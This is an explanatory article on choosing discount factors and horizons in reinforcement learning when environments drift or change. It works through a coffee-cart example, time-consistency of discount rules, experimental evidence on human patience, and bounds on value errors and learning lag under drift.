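# Choosing discount horizons in reinforcement learning when the environment changes

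## What is a discount horizon, and what makes an environment non-stationary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Most of its methods give later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Rewards far enough away therefore hardly affect the present decision. The discount horizon is roughly how far ahead a reward can be and still matter. An environment is stationary if its rules and rewards stay the same over time, and non-stationary if they change. The standard theory of discounting assumes a stationary environment, and the further ahead an agent looks, the more it relies on that assumption.

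### A coffee cart as a decision process

Suppose a program decides each morning where a coffee cart should stand. Each day is one time step. The state is the information the program needs to make its choice, which here is where the cart stood yesterday and how many days in a row it had been there. The action is the location the program picks, and the reward is the day's takings. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

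A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s,a), and usually γ. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the next state and reward. The cart's state therefore has to include how many days it has been at the pitch, because regular customers build up slowly and the location alone would not predict the takings.

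Suppose the old pitch earns 100 a day. A new pitch beside an office block would earn 60 a day for twenty days, while few people know the cart, and 120 a day from then on. Whether the cart should move depends on how the program adds up the future. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of the return from time t, the quantity that the agent tries to make large:

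Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows a particular policy. With γ = 0.9, staying at the old pitch permanently has a value of 1,000 and moving has a value of about 673, so the cart stays. With γ = 0.99 and the same street, the values are 10,000 and about 10,907, so the cart moves. The decision flips at a γ of about 0.98.

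Nobody needs to add up an endless series to get these numbers, because the value of a state depends on the value of the state that follows it. That relation is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

At γ = 0.99, an established cart at the new pitch earns 120 today and is in the same position tomorrow, so V = 120 + 0.99V, which gives V = 12,000. On the last lean day, the value is 60 + 0.99 × 12,000 = 11,940. Repeating this calculation for the nineteen lean days before it gives 10,907 for the morning of the move. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the agent chooses the action in each state that makes the right-hand side of the equation largest.

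### How far ahead does 1/(1−γ) reach?

The weights in the return are 1, γ, γ² and so on, and they sum to S. Multiplying every term by γ removes the leading 1, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore has the same return as an undiscounted reward of 1 for 1/(1−γ) steps. This number of steps is called the effective horizon, and it is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Increasing γ by only 0.009, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the horizon ten times as long.

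Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, note that planners which search a tree of possible futures usually cut off the search at the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The discounted sum itself has no cut-off, and the share of its total weight that lies more than H steps ahead is γᴴ. At the effective horizon, this share is still 35 to 37 per cent for the three values of γ above.

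Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead defines the horizon as the point at which half the weight lies behind and half ahead, about ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps, and calls 1/(1−γ) only a "quasi-horizon". *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it as the smallest number of steps beyond which no more than a chosen small share η of the weight remains. The table sets this share at 1 per cent.

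| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Half the weight lies within | 99% of the weight lies within | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 steps | 44 steps | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 459 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 4,603 steps | 0.90 |

So 1/(1−γ) is a useful convention. An agent with a γ of 0.99 still gives some weight to rewards several hundred steps away, and errors in predicting those rewards can affect its decisions.

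### What is the discount factor for?

People set the discount factor γ for different reasons. It can express a preference. An owner who is indifferent between 99 today and 100 tomorrow has in effect chosen a γ of 0.99. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal. Without discounting, the agent gets the same return whether it arrives early or late, so it has no reason to hurry. With any γ below 1, each wasted step reduces the return. On this view, the discount factor should ideally come from the task.

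Discounting also keeps returns finite, so that policies can be compared. Without it, a cart that trades forever earns an infinite total at either pitch, and the totals can't show which pitch is better. With γ below 1, if no single reward is larger than R, the discounted return cannot exceed R/(1−γ). Discounting also helps algorithms that start from a guess at V and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If two guesses differ by at most D in every state, they differ by at most γD after one round, so all guesses converge to the same answer.

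This argument does not apply when the interaction is certain to end. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to generative models, sets γ to 1 because each run is short and the reward comes at the end.

Discounting also reduces noise in estimates of how much each action contributes to reward. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trained simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to walk. Their stated aim was to maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards, but they still used a discount factor. An action's effect on reward mixes with the effects of earlier and later actions, so estimates of its contribution get noisier over longer periods. A γ below 1 amounts to ignoring effects that arrive much later than 1/(1−γ) steps after the action. This makes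 the estimates steadier but adds a bias that remains even if the agent's value function is accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports the same trade-off in agents trained to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. Larger discount factors covered the long horizon that the task required but made learning less stable.

*Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019) describes the usual practice of training with γ below 1, then judging the agent on its undiscounted total reward over a fixed number of steps. A γ of 0.99 in a published experiment may therefore reveal little about what the researchers wanted the agent to achieve.

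Jiang and colleagues deal with this by using two discount factors. The evaluation discount is part of the problem and determines how a policy's performance is measured. The planning discount is a setting of the algorithm that the designer can lower freely. Jiang and colleagues call the planning discount the "guidance" discount factor, as does *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020). *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the "performance metric", by which people judge an agent, from the "learning metric", which the agent optimises. It uses "metric gap" for the performance lost because the two differ.

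Suppose the cart's owner evaluates with a discount of 0.99 but the program plans with 0.9. The program keeps the cart at the old pitch, which loses about 907 by the owner's measure. If the owner instead plans to sell the cart soon and really does weigh the future at 0.9, the same choice is right. "Use a shorter horizon" can therefore mean changing what counts as success or changing how the agent pursues the same success, and arguments for one do not carry over to the other. Jiang and colleagues found that a planning discount below the evaluation discount can improve decisions when the agent's model comes from scarce data, though it would look like a pure loss if the model were perfect.

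### How can an environment change?

In a stationary MDP the transition probabilities and rewards do not depend on the date. In a non-stationary MDP they do, and so does the value of a state. Chen and Allen write the Bellman equation for this case with a time index:

Vₜ(s) = expected value of [ rₜ + γVₜ₊₁(s′) ]

The value on the right is for the environment at the next time step, which the agent has not yet seen. The best action in a given state may also change over time, so a policy needs a separate rule for each time step.

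Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an arbitrarily changing environment gives no consistent signal to learn from. Researchers therefore assume some structure, often a limit on the pace of change. Under gradual drift, rewards and transition probabilities can change by no more than a fixed amount per step, called the drift rate, so the difference between the environment at two dates is at most the drift rate times the number of steps between them. For example, the offices by the new pitch might lose a few workers every month. Under a regime change, the environment stays fixed for a stretch and then switches at once, as when the office block closes on a Friday. A low drift rate guarantees that tomorrow will resemble today. With regime changes, tomorrow will usually be exactly like today, but it could be very different. Old regimes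 can also return, as term and vacation do near a university.

What changes matters as much as how fast it changes. If regular customers now take forty days to build up instead of twenty, the dynamics have changed. If the owner decides that finishing by noon is worth more than earning the most money, the rewards have changed but the dynamics have not. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, distinguish the two by how they affect the agent's past experience. After a change in dynamics, the agent's record of which actions lead where becomes misleading. After a change in rewards or preferences, that record can still be accurate, but behavior that used to earn high rewards is now a bad example to follow. Observations and available actions can change too, though Khetarpal and colleagues found much less work on those cases.

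Khetarpal and colleagues call a change passive if it happens whatever the agent does, and active if the agent's own behaviour causes it. Many real cases are a mixture. Suppose a rival cart trades on the same street. As long as the rival follows a fixed routine, it is part of the environment, and the program faces a stationary problem. Once the rival starts to learn from where the first cart goes, the takings at each pitch begin to shift, partly because of the program's choices, even though the rules of the street haven't changed.

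Non-stationary environments also differ in what the agent knows about the change. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for simulating non-stationary MDPs, uses a game in which the agent crosses a frozen lake and moves in its intended direction only with a certain probability. That probability falls when the ice gets more slippery. The agent may get no notice of the change, may learn that something has changed but not by how much, or may learn the new probability but have no time to train a new policy. Even when the agent is best informed, the toolkit supplies only a snapshot model for planning, which treats the current environment as if it would never change again, so the agent can know the current environment perfectly and still have no information about later changes.

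Foreseeable change is in principle easier to handle. If takings follow the university calendar, the designer can add the date to the state, and the cart's problem becomes stationary again because the same date and pitch always give the same prospects. Khetarpal and colleagues show formally that adding time to the state makes any problem with non-stationary dynamics or rewards stationary. If the agent cannot observe the variable behind the change, the problem is partially observable, and the agent must infer the hidden part of the state from its history. Whether an environment counts as non-stationary therefore depends partly on what the agent can observe.

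In work on changing environments, "discounting" also means giving old data less weight, and Run and Ding mention discount factors of this kind alongside sliding windows of recent data. These factors set how much weight the agent gives to past observations, which is a separate choice from how much it gives to future rewards.

Moving the cart to the new pitch loses 40 a day for twenty days and gains 20 a day after that, so even with no discounting the move takes sixty days to pay for itself. A program with a γ of 0.99 puts more than half of its total weight on days after the sixtieth. It moves the cart because of takings that depend on the office block still being full in three or four months. If the block empties in the second month, the owner would have done better with a program that looked only ten days ahead and left the cart where it was, though only by luck. This raises the question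 of whether an agent should look less far ahead when its environment will change within 1/(1−γ) steps.

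## Which kinds of stationarity does a discounted objective assume?

Maximising a discounted sum of rewards with one fixed γ assumes that the environment's transition probabilities and rewards stay the same, and that the people who set the objective keep weighing sooner against later rewards in the same way. For an agent that chooses where a street cart trades, the first assumption fails if the office block near the cart's new pitch closes. The second fails if the cart's owner becomes more impatient, even if nothing on the street changes.

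### Why one fixed rule is enough when nothing changes

In a stationary MDP, a policy doesn't need to depend on the date, past events or chance to be optimal. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues prove in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that some policy with one fixed action for each state does at least as well as every other policy, whatever the starting state.

The proof works because the agent faces the same problem tomorrow as today. Suppose today's action leads to state s′. Any policy followed from tomorrow onwards would earn the same rewards as if the agent had started in s′ today, regardless of the date or the route to s′. The best the agent can get from tomorrow onwards is therefore worth γV\*(s′) today, where V\*(s′) is the highest value that any policy can reach from s′. The agent can pick today's action by maximising the expected value of r + γV\*(s′), and the same action will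 be best whenever it returns to the same state.

The textbook also shows that only one set of values, called the fixed point, satisfies the Bellman equation when the agent takes the best action in every state. A learning algorithm therefore has a single target, which it can describe with one number for each state-action pair.

### What survives when the environment changes

Suppose the city announces that the street will close to carts permanently on a set date, and that earnings at both pitches will stay as they were until then. With γ = 0.99, an established cart at the old pitch should move if at least 79 trading days remain. With 78 or fewer it should stay, because it wouldn't have time to recover the losses of the twenty lean days. The cart is in the same state in both cases but the best action depends on the date, so no rule that assigns one action to each state is best throughout.

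Much of the theory still holds. Values still cannot exceed R/(1−γ), where R is the largest possible reward, and the Bellman equation holds in its time-indexed form. Chen and Allen prove that an optimal deterministic policy still exists, although it now has a separate rule for each time step. The values are also still uniquely determined, but they form an infinite sequence V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on.

If the agent knows how the environment will change, it can calculate this sequence of values backwards. Chen and Allen's algorithm sets all values at a distant date H to zero and works back to the present in a single pass. The values just before H are wrong unless the process ends there, but the error in today's values approaches zero as H increases.

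An agent that doesn't know how the environment will change has no such starting point. It can keep one number per state and update it as if the environment were stationary, but then it solves the snapshot model. As Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) point out in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the snapshot matches the real environment only at the moment the agent takes it. The best value in the snapshot therefore generally differs from the best value the agent can achieve in the real environment.

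### Does adding the date to the state solve the problem?

Khetarpal and colleagues showed that, in theory, keeping track of time makes the problem stationary again, so the theorem about fixed policies applies. Chen and Allen tested a learner that does this in a small simulated world.

In the test, a robot must cross a grid of eight columns and three rows, from one corner to the opposite corner. It loses about 10 points per step, with some random noise. Wind in columns 5, 6 and 7 pushes the robot back two, three or four cells, but each column has calm periods in a repeating six-step cycle. Column 5 is calm for one step, then column 6 for four and column 7 for one. The robot would need nine moves without wind, but the fastest route with wind takes twelve steps, including some spent waiting.

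The robot can only get through if it spends four steps in column 6. That column has three cells, so the robot has to occupy at least one of them twice and act differently the second time. No policy with one fixed action per cell can do this. Chen and Allen ran ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and it failed to improve. A version with separate estimates for each time step found the twelve-step route. Both used a γ of 0.999, so the time index made the difference. Chen and Allen's learning curves show only one run of each algorithm, but the constraint in column 6 means that the ordinary version's failure was not due to chance.

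This success depends on repetition. The clock resets at the start of each episode and the same wind returns at the same steps, so the robot experiences step 7 thousands of times. Chen and Allen's proof that the algorithm converges requires the learner to try every action in every reachable state at every time step infinitely often. The table of estimates also grows in proportion to the number of time steps, and has 19,200 entries with 24 cells, four actions and 200 steps. Tracking the position in the six-step cycle instead of the time step would have been enough here, and would need only 576 entries.

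The coffee cart's program, however, cannot repeat a day. It experiences day 40 once, from one pitch, and cannot observe what the other pitch would have earned that day. Lecarpentier and Rachelson say of an agent with a single stretch of experience that "no exploration is allowed along the temporal axis". *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same difficulty for an agent that trades in a financial market. Without an accurate simulator of the market, the agent cannot go back and try another strategy.

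Adding the date can even make things worse for such a learner. If day 39 and day 40 are different states, the program can't apply what it learned on day 39 to day 40 without a further assumption that connects them. If the date matters only through a yearly cycle, the designer can add the position in the cycle instead, and the program will meet the same states again every year. Otherwise, the usual assumption is that change is gradual. For example, *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) assumes that dynamics and rewards change smoothly enough that no policy's performance jumps, and that γ stays the same.

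### Three properties of preferences over time

A fixed γ implies something about preferences too. Suppose a catering firm offers the cart's owner either 100 on one date or 105 a week later. There are three ways to ask the owner about such an offer:

| | When the owner chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Near choice | Today | 100 today or 105 in a week |
| Planned choice | Today | 100 in four weeks or 105 in five weeks |
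| Later choice | Four weeks from now | 100 on that day or 105 a week later |

Stationarity of preferences means that the near choice and the planned choice agree, so delaying both payments by the same amount doesn't change which one the owner prefers. Time invariance means that the near choice and the later choice agree, so the owner decides between "now or in a week" the same way whatever the date. Time consistency means that the planned choice and the later choice agree, so the owner sticks to the plan when the date arrives.

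Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if the near choice agrees with both of the others, those two must agree with each other. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proves this for all amounts and dates. So time-invariant preferences are time-consistent if and only if they are stationary. Many earlier experiments asked only for the near and the planned choice and treated a difference between them as evidence of time inconsistency. Halevy points out that this assumes time invariance.

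Stationarity of preferences has a more general form, which goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960). Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* defines it to mean that if you prefer one sequence of outcomes to another, you still prefer it when the same extra outcome comes first in both. The discounted return with a fixed γ has this property. If two reward sequences have returns G and G′, putting a reward z in front of each changes their returns to z + γG and z + γG′, so the sequence with the larger return still has the larger return.

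Schwarz argues that stationarity is not a sensible requirement for preferences in general. Suppose you like a glass of wine now and then but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you would like one today. You will also have wine in nine days, so you would rather have none in ten. This violates stationarity, yet you and your future self don't disagree about anything. Schwarz concludes that when Halevy argues from time invariance and time consistency to stationarity, Halevy implicitly assumes that an outcome's value doesn't depend on what comes before and after it. Halevy states that the paper does not rely on this assumption.

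An MDP can handle this problem by including the number of days since the last glass in the state and letting the reward depend on it. A fixed reward function with a fixed γ then describes the drinker's preferences about wine, even though they violate stationarity. A discounted objective assumes stationarity of rewards, and how restrictive that assumption is depends on what the designer includes in the state.

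### Do people's choices have these properties?

Halevy put all three choices to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 and a list of amounts from $99 to $110 paid a week later, once with the $100 available immediately and once with it available in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again between an immediate $100 and a later amount. The point at which a student switched to waiting showed how much extra money they required for a week's delay. Halevy held the experiment in weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort and students had little reason to doubt that it would come.

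A coin toss decided whether the planned choice or the later one counted, so students might have made the two agree just to reduce their risk. Halevy therefore ran a second version, with a gap of five weeks, in which only the later choice counted and students did not know in advance that they would choose again. The results were similar:

| Properties of a student's choices | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
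|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Stationary only | 21% | 20% |
| Time-invariant only | 10% | 10% |
| Time-consistent only | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

In the main experiment, 48 per cent of the students were time-consistent, or 60 per cent if differences of up to $1 are ignored. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences, so testing them only once would have missed their inconsistency. More than half of all the students violated time invariance, which a designer assumes when using the same γ at every date.

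Some of these students may have been short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one list, and only four of them made time-invariant choices. If they were short of cash, their state had changed in MDP terms, but their discounting may not have. The experiment covers only one-week delays and modest sums. Still, it shows that one measurement of someone's patience is a weak basis for a γ that an agent will use for years.

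### Which discount rules are time-consistent?

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, is the only time-consistent rule in which a reward's weight depends on its delay alone. Let w(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away. Rewards that are one and two steps away today will be zero and one step away tomorrow. Their relative weight must stay the same if the agent is never to change its preference between them, so w(2)/w(1) must equal w(1)/w(0). The same holds for every later pair, so each weight must be the same multiple, γ, of the one before it.

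Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, derive Strotz's result from a more general one, which allows the weights to depend on the agent's age as well. Let d(k,t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment exactly when

d(k,t) = αₖ · d(1,t) for every t from k onwards,

where αₖ is a positive number that may depend on k but not on t. Multiplying all the remaining weights by the same number doesn't change which policy is best. If the relative weight of two dates does change, however, it is always possible to construct a choice between a reward on one date and a reward on the other that the agent will make one way now and the other way later.

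An agent can therefore use any list of weights, as long as each weight is attached to a fixed date. It could weight all rewards equally until a known closing date and ignore everything after it. It could also give a reward at time t the weight 1/t². About half of its remaining weight would then lie within the next 100 steps at age 100, and within the next 1,000 at age 1,000, so it would look further ahead as it got older without ever abandoning a plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives the Bellman equation for such lists, which replaces γ with the total weight from t+1 onwards divided by the total weight from t onwards. The paper's guarantees require the effective horizon to stay below a fixed limit at every age, which rules out the weights 1/t².

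The rules differ in which of the three properties they have:

| Discount rule | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal weight on the next H steps, none after | No | Yes | No |
| A new γ for the whole future every so often | Yes | No | No |
| Equal weight until a fixed closing date, none after | No | No | Yes |

Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on future rewards falls quickly at first and then more slowly, has the same properties as the rule that looks H steps ahead.

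Counting rewards only a fixed number of steps ahead is a common way to shorten an agent's horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter show that it can make an agent keep abandoning its own plans. For example, suppose an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one plans to collect 2/3 at the second step. When it gets there, it prefers to wait for 3/4, and it keeps putting off the reward in this way forever. An agent with a γ of 0.9 plans from the start to collect 3/4 at the third step, and it does. Lowering γ also makes an agent more short-sighted, but it doesn't make the agent abandon its plans.

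In practice the damage is usually smaller. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, and Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because few games reward endless waiting. They also prove that the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is limited by how much the weights change from one step to the next, so a cut-off far enough away does little harm.

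An agent can also allow for its own inconsistency. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game and prove that there is always a policy that no player would gain by departing from. In the waiting example there are two such policies, one that collects 1/2 at the first step and one that collects 2/3 at the second. In each case the agent collects because it expects that if it waited, it would put off collecting again at the next step. To plan this way, the agent has to know exactly how its weights will change.

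### Can γ itself vary?

Chen and Allen let γ depend on the time step and on the transition from one state to the next, so the weight of a later reward is the product of all the values of γ along the way. They compare this with bond pricing, which often uses a different interest rate for each period. Some values of γ may be above 1, which corresponds to a negative interest rate. The rewards must be bounded, the weights along any path must add up to no more than a fixed limit, and the product of the largest possible values of γ must shrink to zero. For example, a γ of 1.02 for fifty steps multiplies the weight of later rewards by about 2.7, but the conditions on γ still hold if it is 0.99 from then on. In a task that ends after a known number of steps, any nonnegative values of γ are allowed.

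In the windy grid, Chen and Allen used a γ of 1.02 for moves into two cells. Each step carries a penalty, and a larger γ gives later penalties more weight, so the best route avoids those cells. It still takes twelve steps. Learning became less steady, and with noisier rewards the robot did not always avoid the cells. Chen and Allen varied γ to influence the route, and the robot could cope with the wind without it.

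A schedule of this kind is time-consistent if the designer fixes it in advance. Suppose γ is 0.99 for each day until the end of May and 0.9 for each day after that. On 1 June the factors for the earlier days drop out of all the remaining weights equally, so the ranking of plans stays the same, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. But the program can reverse its plan if it applies 0.99 to its whole future until the end of May and then switches to 0.9 for its whole future. If it started work on 25 May, it would move the cart to the new pitch. On 1 June, with thirteen lean days still to go, it would value staying there at about 750 and going back at 1,000, if the old customers were still willing to return. It would then go back, having lost 280 in takings, although nothing on the street had changed.

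## How far do long-horizon values go wrong when the environment drifts?

An agent that plans with a snapshot of the environment gets its values wrong if the environment drifts. A longer horizon increases the error because the agent counts more future steps and the later steps differ more from the snapshot.

### Drifting rewards

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the drift rate of rewards is L. A reward k steps ahead then differs from the snapshot's by at most kL, and it has a weight of γᵏ in the return. Whatever policy the agent follows, its value in the snapshot differs from its real value by at most

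L(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = Lγ/(1−γ)²

This sum splits into the series γ + γ² + γ³ + …, γ² + γ³ + …, and so on. These series equal γ/(1−γ), γ²/(1−γ), and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ)².

The largest possible value is 1/(1−γ), and the error is at most a fraction Lγ/(1−γ) of that, slightly less than L times the effective horizon. When γ is 0.99, rewards weighted by their discount factors lie an average of 99 steps ahead, and a reward can drift by up to 99L in that time.

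If L is 0.001, the error can reach 0.9 per cent of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 per cent at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 99.9 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. This overstates the possible error somewhat, because a reward confined to between 0 and 1 cannot drift in one direction for more than 1,000 steps. Allowing for this lowers the bound to 63 per cent, which is still too high for the snapshot value to be useful.

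Drift this slow can change the coffee cart's best decision. Suppose the office block loses workers, so that takings at the new pitch fall by 0.12 each day, a thousandth of the 120 that an established cart earns there. With γ = 0.99, the snapshot values are 10,907 for moving and 10,000 for staying, so the program moves the cart. But the decline reduces the value of moving by 0.12 × 0.99/0.01² = 1,188, to 9,719, so the cart should stay. Moving would be worth only 9,942 even if the cart could return to its old customers once the new pitch earned less than 100 a day. With γ = 0.9, the same decline reduces the value of moving by only about 11.

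These figures assume that rewards keep drifting in one direction. If each change is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others, the snapshot values are right on average. A change j steps ahead shifts the value by Lγʲ/(1−γ). Because these independent shifts partly cancel, the typical error is Lγ/√(1−γ²) of the largest possible value, or 0.7 per cent at γ = 0.99.

A long horizon does even less harm if rewards fluctuate but stay within ε of a fixed level. Rewards at any two dates then differ by at most 2ε, however far apart the dates are, so the error is at most 2ε times the largest possible value for any γ. *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* shows that Q-learning also still learns near-optimal values when the environment varies only slightly. A low drift rate alone does not guarantee this, because small changes can add up.

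### Drifting transition probabilities

An error in a predicted reward affects one step, but an error in a predicted transition can put the agent in an unexpected state, which affects every later reward.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at each step at most a share L of the transition probability moves from some next states to others. A snapshot of today's transition probabilities then misplaces up to kL of the probability k steps ahead. Each unit of misplaced probability changes the value at that step by at most the gap between the best and worst states, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ). Discounting these errors and summing them over all steps gives a total error of at most Lγ²/(1−γ)³, or Lγ²/(1−γ)² as a share of the largest possible value. For γ near 1, this share is roughly L times the square of the horizon 1/(1−γ).

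The table shows the error for L = 0.001 as a share of the largest possible value:

| γ | Rewards drift in one direction (most) | Rewards move up or down at random (typical) | Transition probabilities drift in one direction (most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 0.7% | No limit below 100% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 2.2% | No limit below 100% |

For example, a machine might pay 1 per step until it breaks down and nothing afterwards. Its chance of breaking down is zero today and rises by 0.001 with every step. With γ = 0.99, the snapshot value is 100 and the real value is about 32. If the machine never broke down but its payments fell by 0.001 per step, the real value would be about 90.

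The extra factor of the horizon depends on how much values differ between states. A breakdown is permanent, so a working machine is worth 100 more than a broken one at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 more at γ = 0.999. At the new pitch, an established cart is worth at most 1,200 more than a newly arrived one, however high γ is, because the new cart earns 60 a day less than usual for only twenty days. Drift in how customers build up therefore causes much smaller errors than drift in the chance of a permanent loss.

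Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026) find the same pattern in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, which studies how fast the optimal values of a snapshot change as the environment drifts. Their bound on this rate contains a factor of 1/(1−γ) for drifting rewards and 1/(1−γ)² for drifting transition probabilities. They assume a limit on how sharply values vary between similar states, and show that such a limit exists if small differences between states fade quickly enough.

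### An error in a published bound

Lecarpentier and Rachelson give a bound that looks milder. If an agent follows the same policy in the snapshots taken at times t₀ and t, they state that its values differ by at most

L_R|t−t₀|/(1−γ)

where L_R is the drift rate of the rewards plus that of the transition probabilities. For rewards this is correct. Both snapshots are frozen, so their rewards differ by the same amount at every step, and the difference doesn't grow with delay as it does between a snapshot and the real future. That accounts for one missing factor of the horizon.

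For transition probabilities, a mistake in the proof leaves out a second factor. The proof requires a bound on how much a shift in probability changes the expected value of the next state, which depends on how much values differ between states. Lecarpentier and Rachelson note that no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), and that a constant function equal to that bound does not vary between states. They then treat the value function as if it varied by no more than the distance between states, but a bounded function can vary much more than that.

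The machine is a counterexample. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is 0 in one snapshot and 0.001 in the other, and the distance between "working" and "broken" is 1. With γ = 0.99, the values are 100 and 91, a difference of 9, but the stated bound is 0.1. Restoring the missing factor raises the bound to 9.9. The original formula holds if the values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

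Lecarpentier and Rachelson use the bound to supply pessimistic values where their worst-case tree search stops before the end of the task. Their reported experiments do not depend on the bound, because the search always reached the end.

### How far does a learner lag behind?

So far the agent has known the present environment exactly. An agent that learns from experience also has to keep up with the changes.

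The Bellman operator takes a guess at the values and computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each date has its own operator, whose fixed point is the set of values for that date's snapshot. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) shows that if the operator's output changes by at most η for any guess, the fixed point moves by at most η/(1−γ). The change shifts each state's value by at most η directly, γη through the value of the next state, γ²η through the one after, and so on. If only rewards drift, η is the drift rate L.

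Small changes in the environment therefore move the fixed point by a limited amount. In *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, Csáji and Monostori (2008) prove that optimal values change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in rewards or transition probabilities, but that no such multiple exists for changes in γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant reward by 11 per cent, and the same increase has a larger effect when γ is closer to 1.

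Zhang also considers an agent that applies the current operator once per step. Each update multiplies the agent's error by γ, but the fixed point can meanwhile move by η/(1−γ). The error can therefore settle at η/(1−γ)².

The reason is easy to see with only one state, where the agent's estimate is a discounted sum of past rewards. The most recent has weight 1, the one before has weight γ, and so on. With γ = 0.99, these rewards are on average 100 steps old, and the agent uses them to predict rewards that are on average 99 steps ahead. If rewards drift by 0.001 per step in one direction, the estimate is off by 199 steps' worth of drift, or 19.9 per cent of the largest possible value. About half of this error is lag, which the agent could avoid by solving the Bellman equation for the current environment at every step. The rest is the snapshot error, which would remain even then.

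### The cost of noise

Real rewards are also noisy, so a learner has to average over many of them. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, works out what this costs when the values are moving. The learner estimates the values of a fixed policy. At each step it replaces its estimate with a mixture of the old estimate and a noisy result of the Bellman operator, giving the new result a weight of α, the step size. Over T steps, the expected squared distances between the estimates and the snapshot values add up to at most

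D²/(α(1−γ)) + ατσ²T/((1−γ)(2−α(1−γ))) + W/(α²(1−γ)²)

The first term is the effect of the initial error, D. It doesn't depend on T, so it matters less in longer runs.

The second term is the error due to noise. The noise in each observation has variance at most σ², and τ measures how long the noise persists. If the noise is independent across observations, τ is 1. If its correlation halves with every step of separation, as it might when bad weather keeps customers away for several days, τ is 3. A smaller step size reduces this term by averaging over more observations.

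The third term is the error caused by lag. W is the sum of the squared distances the snapshot values move at each step. A move spread evenly over 100 steps adds a hundredth as much to W as the same move made in one step. A larger step size reduces this term because the learner catches up faster.

If the learner starts with the right values, the step size that best balances noise against lag is (2W/((1−γ)τσ²T))^(1/3), provided this is no more than 1. The total squared error is then below

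2(τσ²T)^(2/3) W^(1/3) / (1−γ)^(4/3)

If the noise and the movement of the values stay the same, a horizon ten times as long multiplies this bound by about 22 and the bound on the typical error by about 4.6. If the values move a thousand times more slowly, the bound on the typical error shrinks only tenfold, because the learner still has to average out the noise.

In practice, noise and movement also grow with the horizon. Khodadadian applies the result to temporal-difference learning, in which the learner updates each state's value from one sampled reward and the estimated value of the sampled next state. The bound on the noise variance grows with the square of the largest possible value, and the bound on W grows with the square of the horizon when rewards drift and with its fourth power when transition probabilities drift. Putting these bounds into the formula and dividing by the largest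 possible value gives a bound on the typical relative error. Making the horizon ten times as long multiplies that bound by 4.6 when rewards drift and by ten when transition probabilities drift, as long as the best step size stays below 1.

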